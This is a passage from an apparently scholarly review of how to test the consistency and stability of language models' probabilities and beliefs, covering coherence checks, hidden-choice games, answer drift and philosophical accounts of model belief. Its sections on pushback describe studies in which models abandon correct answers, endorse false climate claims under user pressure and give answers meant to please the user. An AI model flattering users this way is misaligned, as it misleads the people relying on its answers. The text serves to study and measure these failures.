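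Random testing can miss many such failures. Fluri and colleagues also checked Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person, by rotating and mirroring positions in ways that make no difference to the game. In 0.6% of 200,000 positions, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. A program that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

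Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten checks on forecasting questions. Six of them are:

| Check | What the credences must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same credence |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P gets no more than Q |
| And/or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" |
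| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q", weighted by the credences in Q and "not Q" |

The last one is the averaging rule behind the martingale property, applied to answers from separate prompts.

Paleka and colleagues measure violations by guaranteed profit too, but against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For a statement with credence $p$ and its negation with credence $q$, the profit is

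$$-2\log\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big)$$

Credences of 0.50 and 0.60 give a profit of about 0.010, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057. Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give them the same score. Which measure is better depends on the use. The logarithmic rule suits someone insuring against rare disasters, who should care a lot about the difference between 0.01 and 0.11.

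Across forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, the more consistent ones had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including the conditional check, but others were poor predictors of accuracy. The researchers then built a forecaster that also answered related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent. This improved its consistency on the checks it had adjusted for, but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency may therefore predict accuracy mainly because good forecasters have both.

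A set of answers can pass every local check and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives each of the three faults in the repair problem a credence of 0.50, and gives any two of them occurring together a credence of 0. Each pair of faults passes the check, because two mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a credence of 0.50. But the three credences add up to 1.5, and the total for mutually exclusive possibilities can't exceed 1. A bettor can sell the model a sixth of a unit bet on each fault for a total of 0.25, and buy a sixth of a unit bet on each pair for nothing. If exactly one fault occurs, the bettor pays out a sixth. If exactly two occur, the bettor pays out two sixths and collects one sixth on the pair. If all three occur or none does, the net payout is zero. The bettor therefore keeps at least 0.08 in every case.

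Local checks take less computation than a check for full coherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a series of checks in which each level allows bets that combine more statements. Checking any fixed level takes a manageable amount of work even for a large bundle, while checking full coherence is NP-complete. Using the linear program doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the number of outcomes in it can double with every independent statement. Andrews and Sarkar kept the program small by using events that all come from a few ranges.

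### A model built to give probabilities

Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, is designed to answer yes/no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested it on 160 short texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels. For instance, a sentence might support a claim, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it didn't apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The tenth question was which of the three labels was right.

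The sum of Jev's credences in "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Variation between repeats of the same question would account for only about 0.013. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, answering without reasoning, the average difference was 0.293 when the researchers used its token probabilities and 0.122 when it stated a probability.

Jev did worse on the three labels together. Its credences in them added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Since exactly one label applies, coherent credences would average one third per label, but Jev's averaged 0.380. That excess of 0.047 is easy to miss in a test of negation, but adding up the three labels triples it. Jev's answers to the multiple-choice question always add up to 1, so a program that needs a distribution should use those.

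Qwen's errors depended on the method of elicitation. With token probabilities, it leaned towards "no", rejecting both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For the label "entailment", it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and 0.42 to the statement that it didn't. With stated probabilities, it leaned slightly towards "yes". Since the model and the statements were the same under both methods, at least some of this incoherence comes from how the researchers read the credences.

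Jev's negation errors averaged 0.142 when its confidence in a label was low and 0.018 when it was very high. Qwen's token probabilities, however, were about equally incoherent whether its confidence was high or low.

### One conversation or several

Asking all 14 stock questions at once almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Filbry and colleagues found a similar effect with questions about politics, business and technology. They gave three models 30 sets of related questions. The sets tested whether a model's credences in a statement and its negation added up to 1, whether it gave a stronger claim no more credence than a weaker one, and whether it gave two wordings of a claim the same credence. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every model failed more than half of the sets of each kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine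 Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

When the questions came one after another in a single conversation, Gemini failed 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B failed one set out of 30. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, did much better. The failure rates for separate conversations sound worse than they are, because any deviation counted as a failure, even giving 50% to a statement and 55% to its negation. The researchers also sampled answers with some randomness, which alone will produce small mismatches.

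Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have nothing that keeps their answers the same from one conversation to the next. That seems right, but coherence within a conversation doesn't show that the models had a settled credence from the start. It may partly reflect arithmetic on earlier answers. If a model has already given a blockade a 35% chance, it can subtract to get 65% for no blockade. If it had first answered 12%, it could have reached 88% just as easily.

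Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect even a perfect text predictor to be incoherent across conversations. Suppose that half the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80% of the formal text comes from the first group and 80% of the informal text from the second. The best prediction is then a 0.8 probability that the claim will be affirmed after a formal question, and 0.2 after an informal one. Both are correct predictions about authors. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim, so if the two figures are treated as credences, a bettor can buy a bet on the claim at 0.2, sell it at 0.8 and profit. More data wouldn't help, because the authors really do differ in this way. The argument applies to pure text prediction, and later training can change how a model answers.

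Dragonevskiy's measurements on small models are consistent with this. Dragonevskiy gave Qwen 2.5 7B each statement twice, once as a yes/no question in Russian and once as a true/false question in English. The model's two credences differed by more than 0.5 for about 13% of statements. These disagreements were concentrated in questions about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer. The model was almost perfectly coherent on capital cities, presumably because it had learned the capitals.

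Jev, however, did not benefit from being asked everything together. When Li and colleagues sent it all ten questions about a text in one request, its negation error stayed at 0.064. Its answers changed no more between joint and separate requests than between two identical requests. The company hasn't published how Jev works, but we would expect this if it answers each question in a request without using the others.

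### The preface paradox

It is reasonable to require three answers about a circuit to be logically consistent, but requiring it of ten thousand answers about everything may be too strict. The philosopher David Makinson illustrated the problem in 1965 with the preface paradox. An author has checked every claim in a long book and believes each one. Because long books nearly always contain mistakes, the author also believes that this one does, and says so in the preface. The claims and the preface can't all be true, yet it would be odd for the author to give up any particular claim, and even odder to deny that the book contains mistakes. A model is in the same position if it accepts thousands of statements and also accepts that some of them are wrong. It would fail a satisfiability check, but could pass if it instead claimed that none of them were wrong.

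The usual reply is that the author has coherent credences. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and the author gives each a credence of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the author should have a credence of about 0.63 that the book contains a mistake. These credences do not allow a Dutch book. As with the cutoff in the repair problem, the contradiction appears only when we accept each claim outright because its credence is high.

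This reply also gives testers a way to tell harmless inconsistencies from real errors. If $n$ statements can't all be true, at most $n-1$ of them are true in any outcome, so coherent credences in them can't add up to more than $n-1$:

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n \le n - 1$$

The probabilities of "A or B", "not A" and "not B" can add up to at most 2, an average of about 0.67. A model that gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 exceeds this limit by 0.6, and a bettor can guarantee a profit of a third of that, 0.2 per unit staked. For the 100 claims and the preface, the limit is 100, so the average can be as high as 0.99. Inconsistency among a few confident answers is therefore always a mistake, but it may not be a concern if it takes a hundred answers to produce.

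The same reasoning limits how far a model must accept what follows from the claims it accepts. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that the uncertainty of a conclusion (1 minus its credence) can't exceed the total uncertainty of the premises that imply it. Five premises at 0.99 therefore guarantee a credence of at least 0.95 in the conclusion, but a hundred guarantee nothing. Dragonevskiy extends the theorem to slightly incoherent credences and shows that the total error along a chain of reasoning is also at most the sum of the individual errors.

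Using credences doesn't help a user who sees only statements without probabilities. An assistant that writes a report with a hundred findings has to assert them, and few readers want a number after every sentence. A general warning that some findings are probably wrong plays the same role as the preface in the preface paradox, and a checker that works on accepted statements should leave it out of the set it checks.

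### Training on the check

Since a bundle check doesn't require knowing the right answers, a developer could use it to train a model as well as to test it. Andrews proposes generating collections of events with known logical relations, asking the model for its credences and penalising it for any guaranteed profit a bettor could make from them. The penalty changes gradually with the credences, so training can reduce it in small steps. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each collection, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that credences given in different roles should agree. Andrews and Sarkar add that rewarding a whole group of answers might teach models to think through related events even when the user asks about only one.

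Dragonevskiy tried a simple version on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Alongside ordinary training on facts, the model was penalised when its credences in a statement and its negation didn't add up to 1, and when it gave the same statement different credences in two question formats. On new statements, the median profit from negation fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for training on facts alone. But in two of the four runs, the model's credences became consistent in ways that had little to do with the truth. It either gave everything a credence of about 0.5 or gave extreme credences that fitted together but were often false. In those runs, it did no better than chance on questions that required a short chain of reasoning.

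Adding a Brier-score penalty on statements whose truth was known mostly solved the problem, with eight of ten runs stable. The median profit from negation was 0.0015, and accuracy on facts was 84.8%, against 83.2% without the two penalties. The Brier penalty alone reduced the incoherence over negation but did not affect the mismatch between question formats, so the reduction in that mismatch came from the coherence penalty. With the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model still collapsed. These are one author's results on small models, and nobody has reported a similar experiment on a leading model.

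Low incoherence can also mislead before any such training. The untrained Qwen 2.5 7B had a median profit close to zero on Dragonevskiy's main set of bundles, but nearly all its credences there were close to 0 or 1. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of its apparent coherence came from unjustified confidence.

Making credences coherent can make a particular answer worse. Suppose the switch is stuck, and a model gives 0.95 to "the switch works" and 0.40 to "the switch is stuck". The nearest coherent credences are 0.775 and 0.225. The Brier score for the two statements together improves from 1.26 to 1.20, as expected from the theory. But a user who asks only whether the switch is stuck now gets 0.225 instead of 0.40, because adjusting for the model's more confident mistake also lowered its better answer. Dragonevskiy found similarly mixed results when adjusting an untrained model's credences to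 the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell by 3.3 points on pairs of differently worded versions of one statement.

Training for accuracy may be a safer route to coherence where the answers are known. Andrews cites work in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training didn't target consistency.

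## Changes of answer without new evidence

A model's answer to a question should normally stay the same if nothing bearing on the question has changed. As noted earlier, irrelevant remarks disrupted models' answers to BeliefTrack's puzzles, and mentioning a cup of coffee made stock forecasts less coherent. Models also change their answers when they were supposed to have made a choice but never wrote it down, and when a user disagrees with them. Disagreement is harder to judge because a user's opinion can be evidence.

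### A secret nobody wrote down

In the 20 Questions experiments described earlier, the model being tested asked the questions. If it answers them instead, it is supposed to think of an object and keep it secret. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) uses this version to argue that a model need not have settled on any object. Suppose a model has said that its object is an animal, smaller than a person and often kept as a pet. The player gives up, and the model names a cat. A person who had thought of a cat would give the same answer every time, but if the player regenerates the model's last reply, it may name a hamster, which fits the earlier answers equally well.

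The argument shows that a model can play without choosing an object, but some models may still choose one. Later text can't affect the activations for the opening instructions, so those activations are the same at every turn. A model could in principle pick an object while reading the instructions and look it up in those activations later.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their answers without new evidence. They gave a model a numbered list of ten items and told it to choose one secretly. The items were numbers from 0 to 99 in one game and things such as animals in the other. A second model asked yes/no questions. After every answer, the researchers used a branch query to ask the first model for the position of its chosen item on the list.

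| | Turns in which the choice changed (numbers) | Turns in which the choice changed (things) | Dialogues with a contradiction (numbers) | Dialogues with a contradiction (things) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

Nearly every dialogue contained at least one change. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the researchers set these models to always pick the most probable token. Versions that reasoned before answering did no better overall. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's rate to 54% with numbers and lowered it to 27% with things. It lowered Claude's rate to 71% with numbers and raised it to 33% with things.

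The samples were small. The percentages for the number game suggest about 20 dialogues per model, and many dialogues shared their opening turns. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Lee and Park's *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that frontier models also fail to maintain a hidden state.

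### Whether a changing choice is a contradiction

One could defend these models by saying that they held several candidates that fitted every answer. Suppose the list is 8, 21, 35 and 64, and the first branch query returns 35. The player asks whether the number is greater than 20, the model answers yes, and the next branch query returns 64. The player then asks whether the number is even, and the model answers yes. Both answers are true of 64, so the conversation contains no contradiction, although the model has disobeyed the instruction to choose a number. The answers reduce the possible numbers from four to three to one, just as they would for a coherent observer.

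The contradiction rates in the table show which models this defence could cover. (The paper's formula counts dialogues without a contradiction, but its discussion makes sense only if the figures count dialogues that contain one, so the table presents them that way.) GPT-4o changed its choice in 43% of turns with numbers but never contradicted itself, as the defence predicts. DeepSeek contradicted itself in most number games, so the defence fails there.

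Even a rate of zero doesn't fully establish the defence. Another model judged the number games and was told to look for two faults: answers that conflict with one another, and answers that imply a number outside the permitted range. It wasn't told to look for answers that rule out every number on the list. With the four numbers above, a model could say that its number is greater than 40 and less than 60 and still pass, although none of the four is in that range.

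The defence doesn't justify the replies to the branch queries either. "I chose 35" and "I chose 64" can't both be true, and a model with several candidates should say that it hasn't chosen yet. But the instructions allowed only a position on the list as a reply, so no model could say so without breaking them.

Forcing a single answer can also exaggerate how much a model's beliefs changed, because when candidates are almost equally likely, a small shift in probability can put a different one first. DeepSeek's choice of thing changed in 38% of turns, but its probabilities moved little. The KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, averaged only 0.09 between consecutive turns. For comparison, if five of ten equally likely candidates dropped out, the divergence would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

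### Writing the choice down

Luo and colleagues report that models' choices shift unless the chosen item is in the context. We would expect this from how the network computes its answers. If the context contains a note, hidden from the player, that says "my number is 35", there is one right answer to whether the number is even, and the model can find it by reading the note. Without the note, the transcript supports 35 and 64 equally well. A model's written reasoning could serve as the note, but many chat programs discard the reasoning after each reply, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

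Putting a model's earlier answer back in the context doesn't always keep its answers consistent. Lee and Park gave 26 models decision problems about student life, in Korean, and then gave each model its own answer back as context. Nobody disagreed with the models and the facts stayed the same, but the newer models had a decision flip rate of 38.5%. The rate fell to 6.9% when the models had to sort what they knew into facts, assumptions and value judgements before deciding, and carried that record forward. Lee and Park think models can mistake their own earlier inferences for facts when the text doesn't separate the two. They measured only consistency, so the more consistent decisions may not have been better.

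Luo and colleagues tried to train the instability away in Qwen 2.5 14B, using about a thousand number-game dialogues without contradictions. One part of the training penalised the model for moving away from its first reported distribution, $P_{\text{initial}}$:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_t \,\|\, P_{\text{initial}}\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{CE}}\Big]$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution from the branch query at turn $t$, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ rewards the model for reproducing the recorded replies to the branch queries. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each part.

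| | Turns in which the choice changed | Dialogues with at least one change | Dialogues with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Reproducing recorded replies only | 32% | 76% | 14% |
| Penalty for drift only | 14% | 95% | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% | 95% |

The penalty made the reported choice much steadier, but the model's answers to the player still contradicted one another in every dialogue. The model had apparently learned to name the same item more often without using that item to answer questions. Even if branch queries consistently return the same belief state, that state may therefore have little influence on what the model tells the user.

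### When a user's opinion is evidence

Suppose a model in the repair problem gives a credence of 0.30 to the switch being stuck, and the technician says, "I think it's the switch." If technicians say this 70% of the time when the switch is stuck and 20% of the time when it isn't, the posterior is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.70 \times 0.20} = 0.60$$

The model's credence that the switch is stuck should change, even though the technician has reported no reading. If technicians blamed the switch equally often whether or not it was stuck, the credence should stay at 0.30.

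The same reasoning applies when a user objects to an answer. Let $p$ be the model's credence in its answer, and suppose users are $k$ times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. After an objection, the credence should be

$$\frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

With $k = 5$, a credence of 0.99 falls to 0.95, so the model should keep its answer, but a credence of 0.80 falls to 0.44, so it should give the answer up. Repeating the objection adds little evidence, since a person who objects once will probably object twice, whether or not they are right. A claim of expertise can raise $k$, but by less if people often make such claims falsely.

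Yielding to a user is reasonable when the user probably has information the model lacks, and when the model was unsure to begin with. Users have better information than the model about their own symptoms, preferences and circuits, but usually not about settled science. A test that only counts changed answers can't distinguish reasonable concessions from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them.

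### Comparing the user with a stranger

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by checking whether an opinion moves a model further when it belongs to the user. They used tasks without certain answers, such as predicting how a negotiation will end or judging whether an action is moral. A model estimated the probability of an outcome in light of some evidence, under three conditions:

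1. The prompt contains only the situation and the evidence.
2. It adds that a named stranger believes the outcome will occur.
3. It replaces the stranger with the user: "I believe" the outcome will occur.

The difference between the first two conditions measures the effect of hearing anyone's opinion. The difference between the last two measures the extra effect of the opinion being the user's. Atwell and colleagues measure both in log-odds. If a model gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75 in the three conditions, the stranger's opinion adds 0.41 and the user's adds another 0.69. A tester who skipped the second condition would attribute the whole 1.10 to sycophancy.

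| | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's | What the extra effect would do to a credence of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | raise it to 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | raise it to 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | raise it to 0.59 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | raise it to 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | raise it to 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | raise it to 0.52 |

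All six models gave extra weight to the user's opinion, but how much varied greatly. GPT-4o mini shifted about four-fifths as far for a stranger's opinion as for the user's. The two small Llama models barely shifted for a stranger's opinion but shifted a long way for the user's, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence.

This comparison has limits in both directions. If a user is better informed than a stranger, giving the user's opinion some extra weight is reasonable. A model that defers far too much to everybody would show no extra effect for the user. Atwell and colleagues also point out that mentioning only one stranger's opinion may hint at what the user thinks.

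Their second measure is whether the user's opinion moves a model closer to or further from the posterior implied by its own prior and likelihoods. The opinion generally increased the error when a model had already overshot that posterior, and usually reduced it when the model had undershot. If the implied posterior is 0.70 and a model gives 0.60, an opinion that moves it to 0.70 makes it look perfectly Bayesian, even though it moved because of the opinion and not because it weighed the evidence better. But the implied posterior accounts only for the evidence in the prompt, so the measure treats even a justified response to the user as an error whenever it carries the model past that posterior. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that opinions can be evidence.

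Training on the most Bayesian of the model's own answers reduced the extra effect for Llama 3.2 1B from 1.16 to 0.12, so the model treated the user and strangers much more alike. This was partly because it had started to defer to strangers: the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

### Pushing back on correct answers

On settled facts, a tester can challenge a correct answer and see whether the model changes it. UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London did this for climate science in a report they presented on 16 November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), they took answers that 15 models had got right and challenged them with increasing pressure, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting invented evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some models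 endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten changed at the first sign of disagreement. The later steps offer more apparent evidence, and a model usually can't check whether a user is a climate scientist or whether a study exists, so some movement at those steps is defensible. Plain disagreement gives a model much less to go on and should overturn only answers it was already unsure of. We would need the models' credences before the challenge to know how many of the changes were reasonable, but a model should be very sure about carbon dioxide.

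Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results for individual models. Illingworth therefore ran a small test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pressing three false climate claims on them in 27 conversations. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini maintained throughout that the claims were false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, in four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is too small to rank the models, but it suggests that not all current chatbots give in immediately.

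*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, a September 2026 announcement from the University of Arizona, describes a test of seven older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a conversation repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call reverberation. Such a model could pass or fail a test depending on which turn the tester stopped at.

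DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest model to persuade with increasingly argumentative prompts, mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret the sarcasm. Its ranking may therefore reflect its style more than its beliefs.

Four of the models, including GPT-4o, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. But a model that dropped every answer when challenged would also correct many errors, and it would abandon its correct answers too. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models with some users who offer valid corrections and others who try to mislead. It finds that models can struggle to both resist misinformation and remain open to correction.

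Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) used models' own statements as the baseline. They had five models generate true and false statements about popular films and novels, verify them, and respond again after a nudge from a user. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that Claude resisted best, ChatGPT and Grok were in the middle, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time. Evans (2026), in *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem*, compares the method to the party game two truths and a lie. A model that accepts a falsehood in this test is often accepting one it made up itself, so ignorance is a less likely explanation.

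A user can influence a model without arguing. MLex's *Phrasing of prompts can shift chatbots' agreement levels, UK testing finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that turning a statement into a question reduced agreement by 24 percent in OpenAI and Anthropic models. Some reduction is reasonable, because a user who states a claim is vouching for it more than one who only asks about it. Models generally appear to move towards the user's view on political questions. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a Brazilian study in which all 21 models shifted their stance towards the user's bias.

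### Which answers survive

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to predict whether it will keep its answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, its accuracy on the same questions fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several other AI agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

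The researchers suspected that an answer holds better if the model also knows the facts around it. To test this, they wrote about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts. A model that knows Viana's career should be able to answer several questions about it. Their score for neighbourhood consistency multiplies how often the model gets the main question right, $p_0$, by the geometric mean of how often it gets the related ones right:

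$$S = p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

If a model always answers the main question correctly and gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is $0.36^{1/4} \approx 0.77$. If it never gets one of the related questions right, its score is zero. Despite its name, the score measures whether the related answers are correct, not whether they agree, so a tester needs an answer key.

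Xu, Zhao and colleagues then compared the top and bottom 35% of answers by this score, looking only at questions the model had always answered correctly. The misleading context here came from other AI agents, in a milder form than in the first experiment:

| | Fall in accuracy, high scores | Fall in accuracy, low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
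| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

Among answers that look equally stable when the question is repeated, the score predicts which are more robust. It does so only moderately well, since even the best-supported answers often failed. The score may partly reflect a model's familiarity with a subject, which would fit the Arizona finding that models are more vulnerable on obscure topics. Model size made no clear difference to the gap in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

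The number and unanimity of the other agents also mattered. When all of them gave the same wrong answer to Qwen3-30B, its accuracy fell from 98% to 81% on high-scoring questions and from 97% to 62% on low-scoring ones. Accuracy on both sets was markedly higher when a single agent gave the right answer. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments found the same effect in people, who were much less likely to follow the majority when one other person dissented. The model's behavior could be a reasonable response to evidence, because a divided group is a less reliable guide than a unanimous one.

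Asking the model to reconsider its first answer in a second turn nearly always helped. On low-scoring questions, it reduced Qwen3-30B's loss from 28.8 to 16.0 points. Step-by-step reasoning before the first answer was less reliable and increased Qwen2.5's loss from 25.7 to 31.6 points. Asking the model to reconsider may have worked better than a user's objection usually does because the request doesn't suggest a different answer.

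The researchers also tried to train this robustness into a model. They taught Qwen2.5-32B a hundred facts it hadn't known, then trained it to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text came first. Its accuracy under misleading context averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The paper acknowledges that the same training could make a false belief harder to correct.

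### Drift without disagreement

Context can change a model's answer even if every added statement is true and none disputes the answer. In another version of their test, Xu, Zhao and colleagues surrounded a question with correct facts about someone else. For example, a question whose answer is Newton might follow a discussion of Leibniz that gives no reason to change the answer. Accuracy on low-scoring questions fell sharply as such facts accumulated, while high-scoring answers stayed fairly stable. The prominence of the other name in the context seems to have made the models more likely to give it as the answer.

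Long discussions can also shift a model's opinions. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) cites work by Geng and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude expressed measurably different positions after extended dialogue. It also cites Dongre and colleagues, who studied how a model's outputs gradually diverge from its goal over many turns, and when that drift levels off. *BeliefShift* itself tests how well models track a user's changing opinions over 10 to 50 sessions. Models that adapted strongly to the user drifted most, while those that stuck to facts missed real changes in the user's opinions.

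A model may change its answer after long reading because the text contains good arguments, so the change isn't necessarily a fault. Lee and Park's experiment avoids this problem by returning only the model's own answer, which adds no information about the decision. For ordinary reading, a tester could give one copy of the conversation the relevant text and another copy an equally long text on an unrelated subject. If the answer changes just as much in the second copy, the content of the reading can't be the reason.

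## Deciding whether a model has beliefs and whose they are

When a model's answers conflict and no new evidence accounts for the change, the conflict alone doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose a model in the repair problem gives a credence of 0.30 to the switch being stuck at turn three and 0.70 at turn nine, and nobody has tested the circuit in between. There are four possible explanations:

- The belief is unstable, so the model accepted one thing at turn three and something else at turn nine.
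- The measurement is poor. The belief stayed the same, but the two questions had different formats, and the format moved the number.
- One of the answers is insincere. The belief stayed the same, but at turn nine the model gave the answer that would please the user.
- Two believers answered. By turn nine the model was playing a different character, and each character's beliefs are consistent.

The models that kept changing their secret item in 20 Questions may never have had a settled choice to report, which would make them an extreme case of unstable belief.

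For any two of these explanations, a tester can run an experiment in which they predict different results:

| Explanations to separate | Experiment | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable belief, poor measurement | At each turn, use branch queries to ask for a probability, a bet and a repair decision | An unstable belief shifts all three together. Poor measurement makes them disagree within a single turn. |
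| Unstable belief, insincere answer | At turn nine, let the model order a spare part where the user can't see the order | After a real change of belief, it orders a switch. If the answer was insincere, it orders a battery. |
| Unstable belief, two believers | Restore the role from turn three in several copies and ask again | An unstable belief still varies. With two believers, 0.30 comes back each time. |
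| Poor measurement, insincere answer | Change only the format, then change only who seems to be asking | Poor measurement responds to the format, insincerity to the audience. |
| Poor measurement, two believers | Put a bundle of questions to both roles in several formats | Poor measurement produces conflicts between formats, two believers between roles. |
| Insincere answer, two believers | At turn nine, set a task that succeeds only if the model uses the belief it has denied | An insincere model can succeed. A different believer tends to fail. |

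These experiments can mislead, because several explanations may be true at once and because a model that keeps pretending even in private would look as if its belief had changed.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

All four explanations assume that there is a belief to measure. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) examine that assumption in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* using interpretationism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy, and forty messages later the model leaves satay off a dinner menu. An interpretationist would say that the model believes the user is allergic if that belief, together with a desire to help, predicts the omission and much else that the model will do.

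The hypothesis has to be fairly simple, because a separate belief for every reply would fit any transcript and predict nothing. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Lederman credit chatbots with a short list of desires: to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus whatever goals the prompt sets. Smolin and Wilder predicted many of a model's decisions from one hidden number, which is the sort of evidence this view calls for. But the definition doesn't specify how much predictive success is enough, so weaker models remain borderline cases.

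*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers the possibility that a model only passes on what people have written, as a photocopier does, rather than having beliefs of its own. On this view, even the model's new sentences take their meaning from human text. But a model can coin a name for something nobody has written about, and it is easier to explain how such a name refers to anything if the model has its own beliefs and intentions.

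Critics such as DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, reply that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems that lack them. The philosopher Ned Block's classic example is a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations. We could predict its replies by treating it as a believer, but few people would say it believes anything.

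Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets this dispute aside with the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it has real beliefs.

Behavioural definitions require less than interpretationism does, because they focus on answers to direct questions. Eric Schwitzgebel's behavioural requirement is that a model that believes something consistently says so, or says things that fit with it, when asked. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. For example, they ask a model whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that accepts the first two premises is coherent on this example only if it also answers yes to the third question. If the model rejects either premise,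 the example doesn't count, so a model could get a perfect score while accepting very few premises.

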